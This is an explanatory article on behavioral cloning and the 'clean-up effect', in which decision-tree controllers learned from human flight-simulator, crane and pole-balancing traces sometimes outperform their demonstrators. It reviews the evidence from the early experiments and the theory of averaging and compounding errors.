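# The clean-up effect: when behavioral cloning produces controllers better than their human demonstrators

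## What is behavioral cloning, and how did "Learning to Fly" turn a pilot's actions into an autopilot?

Behavioral cloning is a way of building an automatic controller by copying a person. A skilled person performs a task, such as balancing a pole or flying a plane, on a simulator while a computer records the system's behavior and the person's responses. A learning program then looks for rules that connect the two, and those rules can perform the task without the person. In the early 1990s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and several colleagues built controllers this way and noticed that some of them worked more steadily than the people they copied, which they called the clean-up effect.

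The demonstrator, also called the "trainer" in early papers, is the person whose behavior the program copies. A trace is the time-ordered record of system states and actions, and a clone is the finished controller. The learning is supervised, which means that each recorded situation is paired with the action the demonstrator took, and the program learns to predict the action from the situation. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the most basic clone as a set of situation-action rules that map the current state straight to an action. These rules contain no goal and no prediction of an action's effects.

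### Skills that people can show but not describe

The background to behavioral cloning was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules. Its builders first have to get the rules from the specialist, and asking often fails. In the 1995 lecture *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie retells the case of a loan officer who happily discussed particular clients and how their loans had turned out, but was reluctant to generalize. Industrial users of machine learning had found a way around this by having the expert supply example cases and a program generalize from them.

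The difficulty is worse with real-time skills, because experts may have nothing to put into words. Michie (1993), in *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, described the skills of highly trained experts as "largely subarticulate" and beyond the reach of introspection. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, likewise held that people with such skills ordinarily cannot communicate them. However, these people can still demonstrate their skills, and a computer can record the performance. UNSW's *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from Claude Sammut's university in Sydney, mentions using behavioral cloning to control complex systems that classical control theory handles badly and to make pilot training cheaper.

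P. E. K. Donaldson in 1960 and Widrow and Smith, in *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems* (1964), worked on machines that learn control by imitation before the term "behavioral cloning" existed. Chambers and Michie (1969), in *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, applied the idea to pole balancing with a program called BOXES. It divided the possible situations into boxes, counted the human's decisions in each one, and afterwards applied the most common decision for each box.

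### The flight plan and the log

A pole balancer has two actions to choose from, push left and push right. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, wanted to know whether the method would stretch to something with more controls, and chose a simulated Cessna. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. It had seven stages, which Bain and Sammut set out in their later account of the experiment:

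1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and fly on until the plane is 32,000 feet from its starting point.
3. Turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees. (In practice the pilots steered for a point in the scenery.)
4. At 42,000 feet, where the last grid line on the ground lies, turn left and head back. The turn ends at a heading between 140 and 180 degrees.
5. Line up with the runway, to within 5 degrees of its heading and with the wings within 10 degrees of level.
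6. Descend while staying in line. The pilots got a hint here, to keep an aiming point near the beginning of the runway.
7. Land.

The simulator evidently measured headings counterclockwise. On an ordinary compass, the right turn from north would end near 30 degrees.

The simulator ran in a loop that read the controls, updated the aircraft's state from equations of motion and redrew the instruments. The researchers changed the redrawing step to write a record to a file whenever the pilot moved the stick or adjusted the thrust or flaps. Each flight produced up to 1,000 records, and the ninety flights produced about 90,000 in total.

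Each record held twenty values, the first fifteen describing the aircraft and the last five giving the control settings. Three of the fifteen were yes-or-no flags for whether the plane was on the ground, had stalled or had exceeded its g limit. Three were angles: elevation (the nose relative to the horizon), azimuth (the heading) and twist (the wings relative to the horizon). The other nine were the speed at which each angle was changing, the airspeed, the rate of climb, the altitude, the remaining fuel and the distance from the runway in two directions. The pilot used a mouse to control the rollers, which bank the aircraft, and the elevator, which pitches its nose up or down. Keystrokes changed thrust and flaps in fixed steps. The fifth control was the rudder, which the pilots did not use.

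### From log to training examples

A learning program could not do much with this raw log. Most of the ingenuity in the experiment went into preparing the data, and each step addressed a specific problem in the log that would have caused the program to learn the wrong thing.

Pilots fly differently. One may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle, since a faster aircraft gets more lift and climbs even with its nose level. Another may constantly nudge the elevator to pitch the nose up or down. Both methods work, but a program trained on both pilots at once would get contradictory examples of what to do in the same situation. So the researchers trained on one pilot at a time and built three separate autopilots. A 1994 review by Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko, which Michie summarizes, supports this practice well beyond flying. It covered four kinds of task and found that the best clones in all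 of them came from a single person's examples.

They also divided each pilot's data by stage, because the right response to a given altitude differs between take-off and descent, and the pilots had known which stage they were in. Within each stage, the learning program learned separate rules for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. With four controls and seven stages, each pilot's data produced 28 sets of rules. When learning the flaps, the program could use any of the other columns, including the settings of the other three controls, to predict the flap setting.

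Timing was harder to get right. A pilot who pulls back on the stick is responding to something that happened a moment earlier, so pairing the action with the aircraft's state at the same instant would attach it to the wrong situation. Ideally, each action would be paired with the stimulus that prompted it, but the log doesn't show what that stimulus was. Bain and Sammut say that people take a second or more to respond to sudden events in flight, with a good deal of variation, and that pilots often prepare a response before the event that calls for it. As an approximation, the simulator kept its recent states in a circular buffer, where new entries overwrite the oldest, and when the pilot acted, it logged the action with the state from a fixed time earlier. This shift applied only to the aircraft's state, not to the other control settings.

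The stick caused a different problem because its effect accumulates. When a pilot pushes it left, the aircraft keeps rolling until the stick returns to the center. To bank, a pilot therefore pushes the stick out briefly and brings it back. The simulator logged every change, including the values the stick passed through on the way out and back. These intermediate values did not reflect the pilot's decisions, but there were enough of them to obscure the values that did. A filter program removed them and kept only the points where the stick held steady or reached an extreme. In control engineering terms, it differentiated the curve of stick positions and kept the values where the derivative crosses zero.

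Finally, the learning program could predict only categories, while the control settings were numbers. A preprocessor therefore divided the range of settings into labeled bands, based on how often each pilot used each setting. A large pull on the elevator became "pitch up 5" and a gentle one "pitch up 1". Bain and Sammut acknowledge that badly chosen bands make the controller's movements too coarse or too fine. They also acknowledge that the program could not merge neighboring bands while it learned, because it treated the labels as names with no order, so "pitch up 2" was no closer to "pitch up 1" than to "pitch up 5".

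### Growing the trees and cutting them back

The learning program was C4.5, written by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. It produces decision trees, which are nested if-then tests ending in leaves, each of which specifies an action. One pilot's elevator data for take-off produced a small tree. If the nose's elevation above the horizon is greater than 4, the autopilot keeps the elevator level. Otherwise, it pulls back hard if the plane is moving and keeps the elevator level if it is not.

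C4.5 grows a tree from the top. It starts with all the examples in one group, tries many tests (is the airspeed above 100 knots? is the twist above 2?) and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It then repeats this within each resulting group. To compare tests, it measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of examples with action *i*. Entropy is zero when every example in the group has the same action. The gain from a test is the entropy of the group before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by their size. C4.5 divides this gain by the entropy of the split itself, so that tests with many outcomes don't score highly just because they divide the data into tiny groups.

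Unless it is stopped, the procedure keeps splitting until the tree accounts for nearly every example, including those where the pilot was late, distracted or correcting an earlier mistake. Pruning removes branches that merely describe these chance events. The program can either avoid creating branches that would rest on too few examples, or grow the whole tree and then cut any branch whose removal does not make the tree less accurate.

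A tree can also be wrong where the pilot made no mistake, because C4.5 builds it only to predict the pilot's setting. For example, a tree that called for high thrust whenever airspeed was high might match the recorded examples well, since more thrust makes a plane faster and the two would often be high together. But the tree would reverse cause and effect, and an autopilot that followed it would keep a fast plane from slowing down.

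Pruning does not distinguish causes from effects, so it would remove a backwards rule like this one if only a few examples supported it, but would keep it if the false connection appeared throughout the log. Only someone who knows how aircraft behave would notice the mistake, and only if the tree were short enough to read.

The researchers decided how far to prune the tree by testing it in flight. They started with cautious settings, let the tree control the simulated plane, then pruned a little more and flew it again. They repeated this until the tree "broke", meaning that it could no longer control the plane properly, and kept the smallest version that still worked. Bain and Sammut give readability as the benefit, but the procedure also added information that no trace contained. Ordinary pruning checks a tree against recorded examples, while this procedure checked whether the plane completed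 its stage.

### From trees to an autopilot

A program converted the finished trees into if-statements in C, which were added to the simulator's code. The trees could not fly the whole route by themselves because they did not specify where one stage ended and the next began. Handwritten code determined which stage the flight had reached and when to switch to the four trees for the next one. Michie and Camacho used the same arrangement for a simulated F-16 fighter with 72 learned behaviors. They compare it to a committee of sub-pilots, one for each control, under a chairman who knows only the order of the mission and how to recognize the start of each stage.

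The training data paired each action with an earlier state, so the autopilot had to wait for about the same interval before acting on the trees' decisions. It held each decision in another circular buffer and sent it to the controls after a set lag. This delay matters a lot in the take-off rule, which stops pulling back once the nose reaches 4. By the time the delayed commands have run out, the nose is usually at about 11, close to where the human pilots put it, so the 4 is not the pilot's target.

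The researchers added another buffer after the delay to smooth the controls. A decision tree can switch a control from one setting to another instantly, so they set each control to the average of the last several values. A longer buffer made the movements gentler. This buffer was not copied from the pilot, and the programmers chose its length, so some of the finished autopilot's smoothness came from them rather than from anything C4.5 had found in the log.

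The left turn in stage 4 shows the pieces working together. Bain and Sammut print the rules for two of the controls, which they deliberately over-pruned to make them readable, so the trees that flew the plane were more complicated than this:

| Control | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rollers | Heading has not passed 114, twist is 8 or less | Roll left, strongly |
| Rollers | Heading has not passed 114, twist is above 8 | No roll |
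| Rollers | Heading is past 114 | Roll right, gently |
| Elevator | Twist is 2 or less | Keep the pitch level |
| Elevator | Twist is above 2, up to 10 | Pull back gently |
| Elevator | Twist is above 10 | Pull back harder |

At the start of the turn the wings are level, so the elevator does nothing and the rollers begin to bank the plane to the left. Once the twist passes 2, the elevator rule starts to pull the nose up, as a pilot would in a banked turn. The rollers stop when the twist passes 8, although the delay presumably carries the bank somewhat further, and the elevator pulls harder when the twist passes 10. When the heading passes 114, the rollers start to level the wings, early enough for the plane to drift on toward 140 degrees, where the turn counts as finished. C4.5 learned the two trees separately, and neither refers to the other control. They are coordinated through the aircraft,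 because the rollers change the twist and the elevator rule responds to it.

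## How good is the evidence that clones outperformed the people they copied?

Much of the evidence consists of short statements by the people who built the clones. In the early 1990s they reported, often without figures, that their controllers were steadier than the demonstrators. Some of them later added that the same controllers failed when conditions changed. The most detailed comparison is in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001), which gives error figures for a pilot and two clones flying the same set of turns.

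### From pole balancing to flight

Michie's group first noticed the effect in pole balancing, where the player pushes a cart left or right along a short track to keep a hinged pole upright. Chambers and Michie had argued in 1969 that a program trained by a person on this task could outperform that person. *Cognitive models from subcognitive skills* (1990), by Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie, is the study that later authors cite for the effect. Camacho and Brazdil credit it with the term "clean-up effect", and Bain and Sammut credit it with the finding. Michie lists it in the 1995 lecture among the studies behind the claim. None of these later accounts repeats the number of participants, the measure of performance or the size of the clone's advantage, so they support little more than the claim that a pole-balancing clone beat its demonstrator.

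Whether a clone outperforms the person it copied depends heavily on the measure. In his lecture, Michie gives the example of a program called Polecat for Windows. John White, who wrote it, added a third action to the game, switching the force off, and based the score mainly on how many times the cart crossed the middle of the track in a set period. A decision tree trained on many games by an expert kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more accurately. But it scored poorly because it made too few of the small errors and corrective pushes that had carried the expert's cart back and forth across the middle. Michie still calls the more accurate balancing the clean-up effect, even though the clone did worse at the game.

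Sammut, Hurst and colleagues made modest claims in "Learning to Fly" (1992). They wrote that their autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots "in some cases". They had only "informally observed" that an autopilot kept to a steadier glide path (the line of descent toward the runway), and they left measuring such differences to future work. They also described a clone that did worse than its pilot because it leveled out late and climbed higher. The flight plan called for leveling out at 2,000 feet, so climbing past that height was an error even if the climb was smooth.

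Smoothness is also a weak test of these autopilots because some of it came from the programmers' averaging buffer. In their later account, Bain and Sammut omit the earlier qualifications. They write that the study found a clean-up effect and that the pruned rules fly "very smoothly", but they give no measurements either.

### Cranes, production lines and a fighter plane

Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko applied the method to a simulated crane for loading and unloading container ships. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič 2001) describes how six volunteers learned to operate such a simulator. They were not told that they were operating a crane, and saw only a row of columns on a screen, six of which showed the state of the system. They had to use the keys to bring all six columns into narrow target bands and keep them there for at least eight seconds. A trial failed if a column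 left its permitted range or if three minutes ran out. Each volunteer had 200 trials, which took about eight to ten hours.

All six crane operators eventually managed the task, but some worked fast and failed more often, while others were slow and reliable. A clone could beat an operator on speed or reliability and lose on the other, so a claim that it did "better" has to specify the measure.

In their own summary, the crane researchers Urbančič and Bratko (1995, *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, Slovenian for "Behavioral cloning with machine learning methods") wrote that in every domain tried so far it had been possible to generate a clone that did the task better "in a certain sense" than the person it learned from. This is a claim that such clones exist, and it doesn't show how common they were. Urbančič and Bratko also say that success depended heavily on the settings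 of the learning program. If researchers try many settings and report the best clone, they are comparing the best of many clones with a person's ordinary performance.

The people were also still improving. After the 200 trials, Urbančič let the volunteers compare strategies and then gave them 50 more trials. One volunteer's best time fell from 75.64 seconds to 56.84, and his average fell from 136.77 to 120.20. The volunteer attributed the gain to one numerical detail he had not known before. A clone trained on his earlier runs might have beaten those times but still been slower than his new ones.

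The crane clones also had clear weaknesses. Urbančič and Bratko warn that in complex tasks such as flying and crane operation, even a slightly different starting state could be a serious problem for a clone. The clones apparently had trouble with the swing of the rope too. According to Camacho and Brazdil, Dorian Šuc and Bratko later used another method to build controllers that handled the swing without difficulty and did better than Urbančič and Bratko's regression trees.

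The evidence from scheduling is the hardest to assess. Kerr and Kibira built a clone that scheduled work on a simulated production line. Michie describes the domain as telephone-line scheduling and cites an unpublished 1993 report by Kibira. Urbančič and Bratko reviewed scheduling, pole balancing, flying and cranes in 1994 and found the clean-up effect in all four. But going by the wording of their 1995 summary, a domain counted if even one clone beat its demonstrator.

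Michie and Camacho made a stronger claim in 1994 about a simulated F-16, reporting that their autopilots flew it "under tighter control" than the person whose records they had learned from. In 1995 they published "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2), where they called their report of the work potentially misleading because it had not mentioned the clones' lack of robustness.

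An autopilot may hold its course better than the pilot on the flight it was trained for and still crash on a different one. A reader who knew only that it held its course better would probably have assumed that it was the better pilot in general. Camacho and Brazdil later wrote that both the F-16 and the Cessna experiments had revealed a lack of robustness. They added that a 1998 version, which gave the clones explicit goals, was more robust but still far from satisfactory.

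### Ninety level turns

For the 2001 study, Camacho and Brazdil chose a single maneuver, a level left turn in a simulated F-16. The pilot has to bank to a chosen angle and hold it, without gaining or losing height, until the plane reaches a new heading. This takes close coordination, because changing one control affects how the pilot must adjust the others.

One of the researchers flew 90 of these turns, with the target altitude, bank angle and final heading varying at random between turns. The simulator showed only the instruments, which made the pilot less likely to react to scenery that the recordings did not contain. The simulator saved the state of the aircraft and the controls ten times a second, for a total of about 481,000 samples, or more than 13 hours of flying. The researchers used half of the flights to build the clones and kept the rest for testing.

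These clones worked differently from the Cessna autopilots. For each control, one tree determined whether the control needed to change, and a second tree determined by how much. The clones then waited for the change to take effect before acting again. They also had the targets for the turn, and the elevator trees used the plane's distance from the target altitude as one of their inputs.

In the recordings, moments when the pilot left a control alone outnumbered moments when the pilot moved it by 36 to 1. The researchers trained the first tree on equal numbers of both so that inaction would not dominate. Before training the second tree, they discarded the pilot's actions at moments when the first tree did not predict one. This would have removed some of the pilot's less regular actions from the second tree's training data.

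The researchers built one clone with C4.5 and another with CART. CART can grow regression trees, which predict the size of a control movement directly. It can also combine several measurements in a single test, while each test in a C4.5 tree uses only one.

To compare the clones with the pilot, Camacho and Brazdil used the mean absolute deviation, (1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *goal*|, where *x*ᵢ is the value at sample *i* and *N* is the number of samples. In other words, they took the distance from the target at every sample, ignored whether it was above or below, and averaged the result. Lower is better. These are the figures for the turns that they had kept out of training:

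| Controller | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| C4.5 clone | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| CART clone | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

Camacho and Brazdil report that the CART clone's deviation from the target was 71% of the pilot's for altitude, 54% for climb rate and 57% for bank angle. The C4.5 clone also deviated less than the pilot on climb rate and bank angle, but its altitude was on average 13 feet further from the target than the pilot's.

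The C4.5 clone could control its climb rate so well and its altitude so badly because a plane that flies level at the wrong height has no error in its climb rate but a constant error in its altitude. An observer who judged the flight by its smoothness could easily miss the altitude error, which is a good reason to be cautious about the informal reports from 1992.

This result is more convincing than the earlier ones. The figures for the training turns and the held-out turns are almost the same, so the clones were not just repeating flights they had learned from. The researchers confirmed the results with four other ways of dividing the flights. They also chose each tree's settings by testing it on recordings, so the numbers don't come from trying many clones in the simulator and keeping the best flier. The C4.5 clone also passed the paper's test of robustness by flying all 90 missions without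 crashing.

Still, the evidence comes from one person flying one maneuver in one simulator, and that person was an author who knew the experiment's purpose. The random targets came from the same range for all 90 turns, so completing them is weak evidence that the clones could handle a different maneuver or an unexpected disturbance. The comparison may also slightly overstate the clones' advantage. The pilot kept every flight within 100 feet of the target altitude, 1,000 feet per minute of the target climb rate and 3 degrees of the target bank angle. Because the pilot's average errors were already far inside those limits, the pilot may not have tried very hard to reduce them further. The paper reports only averages, so we also can't tell whether the clones did better on nearly every turn or gained most of their advantage on a few that the pilot flew badly.

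The clones flew well without predicting the pilot very accurately. On the test recordings, the CART trees that decided whether to act disagreed with the pilot in about 37% of cases. Camacho and Brazdil also tried IndLog, an inductive logic programming system, which learns rules written in formal logic. IndLog's rules disagreed with the pilot about as often as the CART trees did, and they predicted slightly more accurately how far the pilot would move the controls. Yet the IndLog clone could not complete the 90 missions. Its rules contained linear equations, which could produce very large control movements in situations outside the recordings and make the plane unstable. A researcher choosing between the two by their accuracy on the recordings might well have picked IndLog.

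### A clone that succeeded in a different style

In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), Bratko gave a more guarded summary than the 1994 review. He wrote that clones had "occasionally" surpassed their originals in all the domains. He also dropped scheduling from the list of domains and added electrical discharge machining, which shapes metal with sparks.

Bratko then listed several problems. Researchers could not count on getting a successful clone from a given set of recordings, and the clones they did get were typically not robust enough when the task changed. The clones gave some insight into the operator's strategy but did not clearly capture its structure or style.

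A clean-up effect can occur alongside all of these problems. Suppose a laboratory builds ten clones of a pilot and nine crash. The tenth holds its altitude better than the pilot on the practiced route, but it fails on a new route and uses the controls in a way the pilot would not recognize. A report that mentioned only the steadier altitude would be accurate but misleading.

Bratko's pole-balancing experiment shows how far a successful clone can depart from its demonstrator's style. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what it was. They saw four bars, labeled A to D, that showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The cart started 2 meters from the center of the track, and they had to bring it to the middle and keep it there for two seconds. The force was always at full strength, either left or right. To make the task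 manageable, the simulator ran at one-eighth speed, and each student had up to 150 trials.

Bratko then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write their strategy down as a computer program. They wrote many versions over about a week, but none completed the task. Later one of them, Andrej Zalar, recorded two runs from opposite sides of the track and gave them to RETIS, a program that builds regression trees. With the right settings and heavy pruning, RETIS produced many controllers that completed the task, which none of his handwritten programs had done. The recordings were unusually good material, however, because by then Zalar knew what the system was, could watch an animation of it, and had tried to demonstrate the skill as cleanly as a teacher would.

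The clone that Bratko examined performed "rather well", but it reversed the force on the cart about five times as often as Zalar did. The simulation let the controller reverse the force at regular intervals. Zalar typically let five to eight of these opportunities pass before he changed direction, while the clone used almost every one. Judged by the pushes alone, Zalar was the steadier of the two. Bratko thought the clone behaved more like a standard formula from control theory than like Zalar. The formula multiplies each of the four measurements by a fixed weight and adds the results. It then pushes left or right depending on whether the total is positive or negative.

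## Why can a copy outperform its original, and when does it not?

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues attribute the clean-up effect to pruning. A pilot's log contains stray actions caused by inconsistency and corrections made after lapses of attention. According to Bain and Sammut, C4.5 apparently prunes these away and leaves a rule that flies smoothly. They don't test this explanation, but Chambers and Michie had applied the same reasoning to pole balancing more than twenty years earlier, in a 1969 passage that Michie quotes in his lecture. They wrote that a person's choices vary even within one kind of situation, and that "one false step in a real-time task can be fatal". BOXES applied the person's most common decision every time, which removed the less common mistakes.

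### Taking the majority

Pruning a decision tree has much the same effect. An unpruned tree can give a single odd action its own leaf. Pruning removes that leaf and moves the odd example into a larger group, and the tree then assigns the whole group its most common action.

Suppose that a demonstrator has two possible actions in some kind of situation and takes the right one with probability *p*, and that each mistake is independent of the others. If a leaf holds *n* examples, and *n* is odd, the probability that most of them are right is

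Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* examples out of *n*. A demonstrator who is right 70% of the time gives a majority of 25 examples that is right about 98% of the time.

The clone takes the same action every time it reaches a given leaf, so it would always be right in about 98 of 100 such leaves and always wrong in the other two, rather than wrong on 2% of its visits to each one. The gain can still be very large when one mistake is fatal. If a run passes through ten different leaves of this kind, the demonstrator gets through all ten about 3% of the time, while a clone has about an 84% chance of having learned the right action for all ten.

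The same arithmetic can make a clone worse than its demonstrator when the demonstrator is usually wrong. If the demonstrator takes the right action 40% of the time and there is one wrong action, the majority of 25 examples is right only about 15% of the time, so the clone will probably do worse. More examples would make a wrong majority more likely. If the mistakes were spread evenly over three or four wrong actions, 40% could be enough, because the right action would still be the most common.

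### Averaging numbers

A regression tree predicts a number, such as how far to move the stick, and in the simplest kind each leaf gives the average of its examples. Let *b* be the demonstrator's bias, meaning the amount by which the setting is off on average, and let σ² be the variance of the setting around that average. The expected squared errors are:

- Demonstrator: *b*² + σ²
- Clone: *b*² + σ²/*n* + *A*

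Averaging *n* independent examples divides the variance by *n* but does not change the bias. *A* is the tree's approximation error, which arises because each leaf outputs one setting for a range of situations, and the right setting may vary across that range.

With a bias of 1, a variance of 4 and 25 examples, the demonstrator's expected squared error is 5 and the clone's is 1.16 plus the approximation error *A*. The clone has the lower error as long as *A* is below 3.84. If the bias were 3 and the variance 1, the errors would be 10 and 9.04 plus *A*, and an *A* of only 0.96 would cancel the clone's advantage.

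Pruning affects two of these terms in opposite directions. It makes leaves larger, so each one averages more examples but also covers a wider range of situations. This would explain why the Cessna autopilots flew well after a good deal of pruning but failed when the researchers pruned further.

Both calculations assume that the examples are independent, but consecutive entries in a trace are not. Camacho and Brazdil sampled their F-16 flights ten times a second, so 25 consecutive samples cover two and a half seconds, and their errors might all come from one lapse of attention. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With ρ at 0.5, the clone's error in the first example is 3.08 instead of 1.16, and adding more examples would never bring it below 3. Examples from separate flights are much more useful, which is one reason to have a pilot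 fly the same plan 30 times.

The formulas also measure how close each action is to the right one, not how well the whole flight goes. They assume that the clone will encounter the same situations as the demonstrator did.

### Other reasons a clone might do better

Averaging is a sufficient explanation in principle, but several other things were going on in these experiments.

A program does not get tired or distracted. This advantage is separate from averaging, because even a clone of one perfect flight would have it. If it were the only advantage, though, a clone should fly only about as well as a fresh, attentive pilot.

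The clones also had better information. Bratko points out that people struggle to judge some quantities precisely, such as how fast a pole is rotating, and rely on cruder signs, such as whether it is leaning left or right. The simulator gives a clone the exact number. Camacho and Brazdil's trees could use the acceleration of the bank angle and of the climb rate, which a pilot would probably have to guess from how the instruments moved.

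The researchers' own engineering also contributed to the clean-up effect. The averaging buffer smoothed the Cessna autopilots' movements regardless of what the trees had learned. Camacho and Brazdil built a pause into their clones after each correction, though they describe no averaging buffer.

Finally, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues chose how much to prune by flying the clone, which selects for success as well as imitation. This matters because most clones failed. Šuc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, put the usual proportion of successful ones "well below 50%". Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give a theoretical reason why test flights help. A learner that cannot reproduce the expert everywhere must make some mistakes, and they argue that it then needs to interact with the environment.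 A tree with a few coarse stick positions is such a learner, and the recordings alone do not show which of its mistakes will crash the plane.

Still, the researchers kept the smallest tree that could fly the plane, rather than the smoothest, so this selection explains why the autopilots worked but is a weaker explanation of why they were steadier than the pilots. It does not explain Camacho and Brazdil's result, because they tuned their trees on recordings and mention testing settings in the simulator only as future work.

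### How to separate the causes

An experiment could separate these explanations by building several clones from one pilot's traces and changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| Each leaf gives its most common action, or draws an action at random in the proportions the pilot used | Averaging |
| The smoothing buffer is on or off | Smoothing by the programmers |
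| The researchers choose the pruning by prediction on held-out recordings, or by test flights | Selection for success |
| The clone reads exact values, or values rounded to what the pilot could see | Better information |
| The pilot flies a few turns while rested, or many in a row | Fatigue |

The first comparison, between the ordinary clone and one that draws its actions at random, is the most important. The random clone also never tires, reads the same exact values and uses the same buffer, so it lacks only the majority vote. If it flew as well as the ordinary clone, averaging could not be why either beat the pilot. Each random draw would have to last about as long as the pilot's lapses, or the smoothing buffer would cancel out most of the randomness. Neither Sammut, Hurst and colleagues nor Camacho and Brazdil ran such a comparison.

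### Habits and mixed styles

The formulas show that a clone can remove only the mistakes its demonstrator sometimes avoids, so the effect can fail when a mistake is consistent. If a pilot starts every turn two seconds late, all 25 examples are late, and so is their average.

Averaging can also create mistakes that no demonstrator made. Suppose one pilot avoids a tower by steering 3 units to the left and another by steering 3 units to the right. Both actions are correct, but a controller that averages them flies straight into the tower.

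A majority vote avoids that result but can still fail, because the program learns each control separately. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator. When the plane sinks, the first pilot leaves the elevator alone and the second moves it by varying amounts, so "no change" may be the most common elevator action. For the same reason, "no change" may be the most common throttle action. A clone trained on both pilots would then let the plane sink, although either pilot would have corrected it. Training on one pilot at a time reduces this risk, but a single pilot can also change style between flights.

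### Why good pilots can be bad demonstrators

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues remarked in "Learning to Fly" that "good pilots are bad". A good pilot rarely drifts far off course, so the log contains few examples of how to get back. A clone trained on that log does not learn how to recover when it drifts.

Pruning can make this worse. A correction after a lapse of attention is the right response to a bad situation, but it looks like noise if such situations are rare in the log. Pruning that makes a clone smoother on its usual route may therefore remove the only record of how to recover.

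In the crane experiments, the fastest operators accelerated hard, let the load swing and then stopped the swing with precisely timed movements. Slower operators avoided large swings. Šuc and Bratko report that the slow, conservative traces were by far the most useful for building regression trees, because the trees had trouble controlling the swing.

One way to capture missing situations is to make the demonstrator's task harder. Bain and Sammut write that training with noise can make a clone more robust to some extent. In a flight simulator, the noise could be turbulence, which would repeatedly push the plane off course and so add recoveries to the log. More recent theory supports this approach. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that training on an expert's own runs can guarantee a match only near those runs,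 and finds large gains from collecting data more widely.

Wider coverage makes the clone more robust, but if the amount of flying stays the same, it leaves less data to average in each situation. Suppose that 250 examples fall into ten kinds of situation, with 25 in each. A demonstrator who is right 70% of the time then gives a correct majority about 98% of the time. If turbulence spreads the examples over fifty kinds, each has only five, and the majority is correct about 84% of the time.

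### How small errors grow

A clone's mistakes also change what it encounters next. If it banks slightly too far, it reaches a situation a little outside the recordings, where its next action is less reliable and may take it further out.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a clone's mistakes can compound. Suppose a clone disagrees with its demonstrator with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts *T* steps, each with a cost of at most 1. At each step the clone has a chance ε of making its first mistake, which can spoil all the remaining steps, so the expected extra cost can reach about *T*²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that each affected a single step would add up to 0.1 on average.

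Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The clone performs the task, the demonstrator labels the situations the clone reached with the right actions, and the program retrains the clone on the old and new examples together. The new examples show how to recover from the clone's own mistakes, rather than from random disturbances as turbulence does.

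The *T*²ε bound is a worst case that counts every disagreement with the demonstrator as a possible mistake, but the clean-up effect depends on some disagreements being improvements. Camacho and Brazdil's CART clone disagreed with the pilot often enough to make the bound useless over a flight of any appreciable length, yet it flew more accurately than the pilot. Presumably it helped that the clone kept measuring and correcting its distance from the target, so a poor action did little lasting harm.

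Quadratic growth is not inevitable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the performance gap between clone and demonstrator grows at most in proportion to *T* if the program trains with the logarithmic loss (a measure of error), uses the same rule at every step and can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly. The demonstrator must also always do the same thing in the same situation. For an inconsistent demonstrator, the only kind whose performance a clone can clean up, they found that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although growth becomes linear again under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

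The delay in the Cessna autopilots may have partly protected them from compounding errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that errors can grow as fast as 2ᴴ over *H* steps, but that predicting the demonstrator's actions from states *k* steps old can cut this growth to about (*k* + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ. For 20 steps and a delay of 5, the growth factor is roughly 1,300 instead of a million. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues used older states only to allow for the pilots' reaction time, and it is unknown whether this also made their clones more stable.

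### Learning the route and the aircraft separately

Dorian Šuc and Ivan Bratko addressed brittleness with "indirect controllers", which learn from the traces both the trajectory the operator is trying to follow and how the system responds to each action, rather than a rule that maps situations directly to actions. At every step, the controller computes the desired next state, predicts the result of each possible action and takes the one that comes closest. After a disturbance, it can still compute how to return to the trajectory, even if the operator never had to. *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* (Šuc and Bratko, 2000) reports that this usually works better than direct cloning.

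On the crane, the researchers were able to use traces from the fastest operator, whose style had been hard to copy. From one of these traces, the program learned to speed up the trolley as the rope's angle increases and slow it down as the angle decreases, which reduces the swing. The resulting controller finished faster than the operator had in that trace, although the researchers had adjusted its rope-length rule by hand so that the load would stop at the right height.

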